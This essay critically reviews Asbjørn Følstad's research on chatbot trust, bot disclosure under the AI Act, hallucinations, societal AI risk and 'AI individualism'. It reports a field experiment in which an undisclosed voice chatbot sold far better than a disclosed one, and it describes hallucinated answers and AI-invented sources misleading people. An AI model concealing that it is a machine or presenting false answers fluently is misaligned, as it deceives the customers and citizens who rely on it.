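Følstad and colleagues advise companies to make breakdowns rarer and to keep customers from leaving straight after one, because a later success can restore trust. They also suggest starting with low-criticality tasks and, when customers hesitate to use the chatbot for something important, telling them what information it can draw on. Unlike making breakdowns rarer, keeping customers talking may improve only their opinion of the chatbot, not the chatbot itself. If it cannot explain a strange transaction but then tells a customer the loan rates, she may trust it more even though the transaction is still unexplained. Customers' hesitation about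 important tasks may also be justified, and the researchers do say that the chatbot must deliver the quality customers expect.

### A chatbot that admits doubt

In an earlier study, *Conversational Repair in Chatbots for Customer Service* (2019), Følstad and Taylor tested a design that could help users decide when to rely on an answer. They worked with the Norwegian bank SpareBank 1 SR-Bank on a chatbot that real customers were using. When the software's confidence in its interpretation of a question fell below a threshold, the chatbot said it was unsure and suggested likely alternatives. They compared samples of conversations from immediately before and after the change, 700 in all. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the new design substantially reduced the share of irrelevant answers but made little difference to whether conversations ended successfully.

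A customer who sees "I'm not sure" learns that this particular answer may be wrong, which she could not learn from a general statement about the chatbot's abilities. The message is useful only if it tends to appear when the answer is wrong. Følstad and Taylor did not measure trust, so the study does not show whether customers relied on the chatbot more wisely. The success rate may have stayed flat because customers could already see mistakes such as an answer about credit cards to a question about mortgages, so an admission of doubt added little. It would be more useful from a chatbot whose mistakes are hard to see.

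### Wrong answers that look right

The Boost Bank chatbot failed by telling users that it could not help, whereas a language model's hallucinations can go unnoticed. Følstad and colleagues note that language models could make breakdowns much rarer but less accurate answers are a risk, and they advise companies to balance the two. Trust ratings taken straight after a conversation would be a poor way to judge that balance, because they could rise if false answers replaced open failures.

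In the 2022 study, participants could not check the interest rates the chatbot quoted for Boost Bank, because the bank does not exist. The average trust rating for that task was still above 5 in all six groups. The ratings would presumably have been the same if the chatbot had quoted 2% instead of 3%.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested with 5,151 people whether signs of reliability affect how people rate a chatbot's answers. Participants saw a right or wrong answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions included a sign of how reliable the answer was, such as a confidence percentage or a list of sources. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated it again. The signs had a small effect on the first ratings and none on the second. Outside an experiment, people are usually in the position of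 the first rating, where they don't know whether the answer is right.

Medical questions made people sceptical whichever sign they saw. This fits what participants in the 2024 experiment said before they started, and gives some reason to doubt that stakes make no difference. Interviews with eight users also showed that confidence scores were hard to interpret. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and one thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked.

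*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust in the system but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people deal with false answers and found few direct studies of companies' own chatbots in real settings. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, and note that most studies measure only reliance. General warnings had little effect. Medical students who saw the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't see it. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, as they helped people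 catch errors in three kinds of task. In another experiment they reviewed, people who used a language model to choose a car were more satisfied even when their choices were less accurate.

People may react differently when they discover a hidden failure later. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 people, 49% said that their experiences of hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. These changes are self-reported, and some participants probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. One of them wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". A participant at Boost Bank knew exactly which question had gone unanswered, but someone who has just learned that fluent answers can be false can't tell which earlier answers were wrong, so it is reasonable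 for them to doubt those too.

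## His arguments on disclosure, ethics and the effects of AI on society

Følstad's experiments measured how individual people reacted to a chatbot over a few minutes. He and various colleagues have also written about larger questions, such as what chatbot makers owe their users and what happens when a whole society relies on AI. Much of this writing proposes research or takes a position, so its value depends mainly on its arguments.

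### The 2021 research agenda

In *Future directions for chatbot research*, Følstad, Araujo and colleagues (2021) proposed a research agenda for the next five years. The 15 authors based it on discussions at the CONVERSATIONS workshops. At the first workshop, in 2017, about half of the 30 participants listed the field's main problems and sorted them into topics. At the 2019 workshop, about half of the 50 participants discussed six topics in groups, and the authors developed the results into an article over the following year. The proposals are therefore the group's rather than Følstad's in particular. Most of the people involved worked in Europe, which the authors mention as a limitation.

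Følstad and his colleagues thought chatbot research had paid too little attention to ethics. General guidelines for AI existed, but conversation raises problems of its own, such as how a chatbot obtains consent or affects children emotionally. They proposed "ethics by design", a phrase modelled on privacy by design, the practice of building data protection into a product from the start. As a first step, they suggested working out what the EU expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI mean for chatbots. They also wanted research on how to avoid bias and discrimination, cope with machine learning that is hard to inspect, and prevent misuse.

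This shows designers when to think about ethics, but not what to do when two principles conflict. A health chatbot for teenagers protects privacy best if it forgets every conversation, but it may need to remember them to notice that a user is becoming desperate. The paper raises the general problem with the question "Whose (and which) values should guide design practice within a global marketplace?" but does not answer it.

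One proposal, "Inclusive design with and for diverse user groups", is mostly about the people who make chatbots, though its title suggests a plan to involve groups such as disabled people in designing them. Følstad and his co-authors want tools that let people without programming skills build chatbots, so that experts in a subject can do it themselves. They argue for attending to diverse users elsewhere in the agenda, citing evidence of gender bias in chatbot design and of voice assistants that understand some English dialects better than others or work badly for people with speech impairments.

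Tools that make chatbots easier to build will not necessarily fix those problems, and the authors warn that they can hide bias in the data behind a chatbot. A nurse who builds a chatbot without writing code may not be able to tell that it misreads patients who write in a second language, even though she knows her patients well.

The agenda also calls for research on whether chatbots lead people to share too much about themselves, and on the possible harm of making chatbots too human-like. Følstad and his co-authors also ask whether people who give Alexa curt orders will start talking to their partners the same way. They present these as questions to investigate and do not claim that the harms occur. Følstad's later experiments on human-likeness covered only its effect on trust and emotion, so they do not answer the question about oversharing.

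### The duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine

Bot disclosure means that the chatbot or its provider tells users they are talking to a machine. The 2021 agenda has one sentence on a legal duty to do this. The AI Act, then only a proposal, would require service providers to ensure users know when they are dealing with a machine, and the agenda calls this requirement particularly relevant to chatbots. Just before this, it mildly approves of the Act as a whole, saying it will help strengthen "aspects of ethical concern" in AI systems. The agenda gives no argument for or against the disclosure rule itself.

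The rule is now law under Article 50 of the Act. Providers must design a chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system by the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. Some uses in law enforcement are exempt. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. John (2026) reports in *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August* that the maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, and that the European Commission published guidelines on 20 July. Lawmakers have postponed some of the Act's duties for high-risk AI, as El Español's *El AI Act entra en una nueva fase* (2026) explains, but not the chatbot rule.

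The Act requires providers to inform people that they are dealing with a machine, but the agenda summarises this as ensuring that people are aware of it. The difference is small but important, because a customer who scrolls past a notice has been informed but is still unaware. In Følstad and Skjuve's 2019 interviews, two of the 24 participants discovered only during the interview that they had been talking to a machine.

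### What Følstad says about disclosure

In 2022 Følstad and Anders Mærøe contributed a position paper, *The Ethics of Chatbots in Public Sector Service Provision*, to a workshop on the ethics of conversational interfaces (ACM CUI, *Accepted position papers*). Mærøe's employer, Prokom, supplies Kommune-Kari, the municipal chatbot that Følstad used as an example in his teaching. Følstad also co-wrote the workshop proposal, *Ethics of Conversational User Interfaces* (Lee, Sin and colleagues, 2022). In the call for papers (reproduced in ISPR's *Call*, 2021), the organisers asked participants to be alert to vulnerable people who might reveal too much or misunderstand a chatbot's "transparency cues".

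His clearest statement on disclosure comes from a study of Kommune-Kari the following year, *The Human Likeness of Government Chatbots*. In it, Følstad, Larsen and Bjerkreim-Hanssen call uncertainty and deception about whether a chatbot is a machine "undesirable", and consider it important to curb both to meet the transparency requirements for trustworthy AI. They say that such confusion could bias people's decisions or give them false ideas of what the chatbot can do. They also cite experiments in which human-likeness made users more compliant or affected their willingness to donate, and point out that providers could use human-likeness to steer people. On the proposed law, the study concludes only that chatbots offering general public information can comply with it, which is not an endorsement.

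Kommune-Kari served about 100 municipalities, home to roughly a third of Norway's population. It had a woman's name and a cartoon face, but its welcome message identified it as a chatbot. All 16 citizens the researchers interviewed said this was clear. Of 18 municipal employees who looked after the chatbot, 13 had seen some users write to it in unproductive ways, for example by spreading a question over several messages. One recalled that some people had perhaps believed in the early days that it was a real person.

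The researchers also analysed 2,663 conversations. Half of the opening messages had 19 characters or fewer, and a typical one was "Where is covid test". They classed 95% of the conversations as utilitarian and 5% as social, and took this as a sign that people were not treating the chatbot as a person.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked the 16 citizens to use the chatbot at least twice before the interview, so the request presumably told them it was a chatbot. Even if the sample had been random and nobody had been told, 16 out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% of all users being unaware (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The short messages are not a clear sign either, because the welcome message asked for short sentences. And a conversation counted as social only if the user both included a politeness marker, such as a greeting, and used a word like "I"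 or "you", so someone who wrote "Hello, when does the library open?" would have counted as utilitarian.

Prokom also employed one of the authors, selected the conversations and recruited the municipal employees through its network. Because it sells a chatbot with a human name, it has some interest in a finding that the name confuses nobody, though this does not make the findings wrong.

One employee said Kari was clearly not a person because it kept producing new links and buttons. A chatbot built on a language model may lack such cues, and the researchers call for new studies as these chatbots arrive. Providers should still be able to comply, as the researchers concluded, since a notice takes one line of text, but the finding that most users hardly need the notice may no longer hold. The interviews also hint at the oversharing that the 2021 agenda proposed as a research topic. One employee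 reported "very personal questions", even though Kari asked users not to write personal information.

### When disclosure costs trust

Companies have a commercial reason not to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. In a field experiment that Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu published in 2019, a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A voice chatbot sold as well as proficient human staff when it did not disclose that it was a machine. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curter and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic. Disclosing later reduced purchases less, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now rules that out.

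One reply is that trust gained by concealment is not appropriate trust. Følstad does not make this argument in the Kommune-Kari study, but it applies the distinction between trust and trustworthiness from his 2024 talk. If appropriate trust only means the right amount of trust, a customer who mistakes a good chatbot for a good employee may still trust it appropriately. The reply therefore needs a further condition, that her trust rests on something true about the system. Følstad's statement in the same talk that trustworthy AI provides "a sound basis for trust" supports this condition. The customer's trust has no such basis, because her beliefs about the chatbot's competence as a human adviser would give her no reason to trust it less if it got worse.

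The experiment also gives some support to the companies' side. If the chatbot was as competent as the staff, customers who hung up because it was a machine trusted it too little, and disclosure had moved them further from appropriate trust. But sales are a poor measure of what customers deserve to be told, because a chatbot can be excellent at selling loans that people would be better off without. The experiment shows that disclosure can reduce a company's sales, but not how many of the customers who didn't buy were worse off as a result.

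### AI as a risk to the whole society

Bot disclosure concerns one user and one system, but Følstad and Brandtzaeg have also written about risks that come from AI as a whole. In their 2025 position paper on Risk Society, they argue that assessing systems one at a time misses these risks. They wrote the paper for a workshop on AI governance, with funding from THEMIS 5.0.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck developed the theory of Risk Society in the 1980s. Beck thought modern societies had become as occupied with producing and distributing risks as they were with wealth. He had in mind dangers such as nuclear energy, industrial pollution and climate change. Such risks are side effects of technological progress, not the work of an enemy. They cross borders and are hard to predict or control, and the public may be too alarmed about some and too relaxed about others.

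Beck did not discuss AI, but Følstad and Brandtzaeg see three similarities between AI and the risks he described. AI is global, since companies everywhere build on it. Its effects are diffuse and surprising. Language models changed higher education more than people had foreseen, while early forecasts of labour market upheaval were later toned down. It is also often unclear who is responsible or who the victims are, because many providers offer similar systems or build on the same underlying models.

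The paper gives no worked example of a risk that single-system assessment would miss, but recruitment tools can illustrate one. Suppose five employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the tools make their mistakes independently, all five will reject only one qualified applicant in 100,000. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, all five will reject 10,000 in 100,000. Testing each tool separately would show a 10% error rate in both cases. Følstad and Brandtzaeg are therefore right on this point, and better testing of individual systems would still miss the risk.

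They conclude that somebody must assess trustworthiness at the level of society, perhaps by extending the EU expert group's requirement of societal and environmental well-being across systems and providers. They also argue that research on AI risk should become an "open research commons", where people share questions, data and analyses, and the public takes part alongside experts. This idea follows earlier work on knowledge as a resource that a community manages together.

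#### Who would do the assessing, and by what measure

Følstad and Brandtzaeg want wide participation partly because the public may distrust assessments made only by researchers and AI experts. Teknologirådet, the Norwegian Board of Technology, held a workshop of this kind, where citizens discussed AI in public services using cases such as a personalised AI psychologist and a system for predicting which young people need help. The participants advised the authorities to be cautious with prediction, to start where the consequences are small, and to let AI supplement professionals without always replacing them.

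That is useful advice on what to prioritise. But a citizens' workshop could not discover that five employers were rejecting the same people without the employers' records. A research commons can invite companies to share such records but cannot require them to. The paper does not say who would require it, and a commons that relied on voluntary sharing would probably learn most about the companies with the least to hide.

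Følstad and his co-authors admit that nobody yet understands well how to identify AI risks systematically or assess trustworthiness at the level of society. Existing tools mostly have a narrower purpose. ETAPAS, the EU project that funded the Kommune-Kari study, compared its own platform for public administrations with the EU expert group's self-assessment tool, and both help an organisation check its compliance with ethical requirements. The recruitment example has an obvious measure, the share of qualified applicants whom every employer rejects. For democracy or the labour market, people disagree about what to count and how to weigh it, and the term "societal well-being" doesn't specify a measure.

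#### Earning trust or only raising it

Følstad and Brandtzaeg hope that open research will make the public trust AI more, because people will see that others are studying its risks and addressing them. Addressing the risks matters far more for trust than studying them. Inspections give diners good reason to trust restaurants if inspectors can close dirty kitchens. If inspectors could only publish articles about them, diners would be better informed but would have no general reason to eat out with more confidence.

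Honest research may also find that a risk is serious and that nobody has it under control, in which case public trust should fall. That would be a success by the standard of Følstad's 2024 talk, but a failure if the aim were to foster trust. The paper notes that popular perceptions can be too alarmist or too complacent, and open research could correct both errors. Correcting them would have been a better aim for the proposal, and much more consistent with the rest of Følstad's position.

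### A more sceptical sociology of risk

Følstad and Brandtzaeg treat European guidelines as a good starting point. Critics who apply the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of risk doubt that the AI Act can create the conditions for trustworthy AI at all. Luhmann distinguished risk, which people take through their own decisions, from danger, which other people's decisions impose on them. The critics' first objection is that the Act presents a political agreement as a risk assessment. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk largely because they threaten fundamental rights, but politicians negotiated the list according to their values rather than deriving it from a calculation.

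They also argue that the Act's idea of trust is circular. People are supposed to trust AI because it respects their rights, but they need a reason to trust it only because it may violate those rights. This second complaint is less convincing. Food hygiene laws exist because food can poison people, and compliance with those laws is still a decent reason to trust a restaurant. The critics are more convincing when they point out that the Act itself allows for a system that meets every requirement and still presents a risk.

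Their best point is that people affected by AI may have no choice about it. An employee whose company evaluates her with AI faces a danger in Luhmann's sense, and her options are the same whether or not she trusts the system. In *We All Become Partners with AI, Whether We Want to or Not*, Jaere recounts how the municipality of Tromsø based a proposal to close eight schools on a report with sources that AI had invented. The parents had not relied on a chatbot, so matching their trust to its quality would not have protected them. Følstad defines trust as a user's willingness to rely on a system, which is of little help to people in this position. The Risk Society paper improves on this by starting from everyone AI affects, not only those who use it.

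### AI individualism

One possible effect of AI on society is that people come to need each other less. Brandtzaeg, Marita Skjuve and Følstad call this "AI individualism" in a 2025 book chapter. The term adapts "networked individualism", an idea from the early 2000s that the internet and mobile phones let people build personal networks beyond family and neighbours. In AI individualism, the AI itself takes on some of the roles that people used to fill, such as adviser, collaborator or confidant. This can make individuals more independent but may also weaken communities.

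A related study by members of the same group, *Emerging AI individualism*, is about how young people fit social AI into everyday life. Their project on AI in society gathered open-ended questionnaire answers from 166 high school students about how they used AI. Jaere quotes one student who liked that ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI "go straight to the point", which saved the student from searching in books or online. Another confided in ChatGPT about "difficult things" and felt it gave comfort and useful advice.

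Such answers show that some teenagers use chatbots for support as well as schoolwork, but not how common this is in Norway or whether it weakens ties to other people. The chatbot has taken a friend's place only if the student would otherwise have talked to one. If she would have told nobody, it might even have helped her find the words to use with a friend later. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same young people over time and ask about both their friendships and their chatbot use.

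In an online experiment from the same project, which Skjuve, Følstad and others published in 2025, participants compared a chatbot's answers to mental health questions with a professional's, without knowing which was which. More than half preferred the chatbot's, fewer than 20% preferred the professional's, and about 30% chose both. Because the test was blind, enthusiasm for AI can't explain the result. But people may prefer an answer because it is warmer or clearer, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot's advice was sound. Judging by the sales experiment, labelling the chatbot's answers might also have changed some participants' preferences.

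Brandtzaeg goes further than these findings in his remarks to Jaere, where he speaks for himself and not for Følstad. He says AI can weaken critical thinking, and that people can largely avoid social media but not AI, because companies have built it into word processors, email and newspapers. He also worries about "model power", the influence of whoever supplies the picture of reality that others have to accept. He estimates that as little as 0.1% of what goes into models like ChatGPT is Norwegian, so Norwegians who ask them for advice mostly get an American view of the world.

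The questionnaire answers in *Large language models in daily life*, which Følstad also worked on, are less worrying, since many participants felt they could do without the models. But Brandtzaeg says that he and his colleagues reviewed studies in which people described themselves as critical of AI and followed its advice anyway. A questionnaire would record their criticism but not whether they followed the advice.
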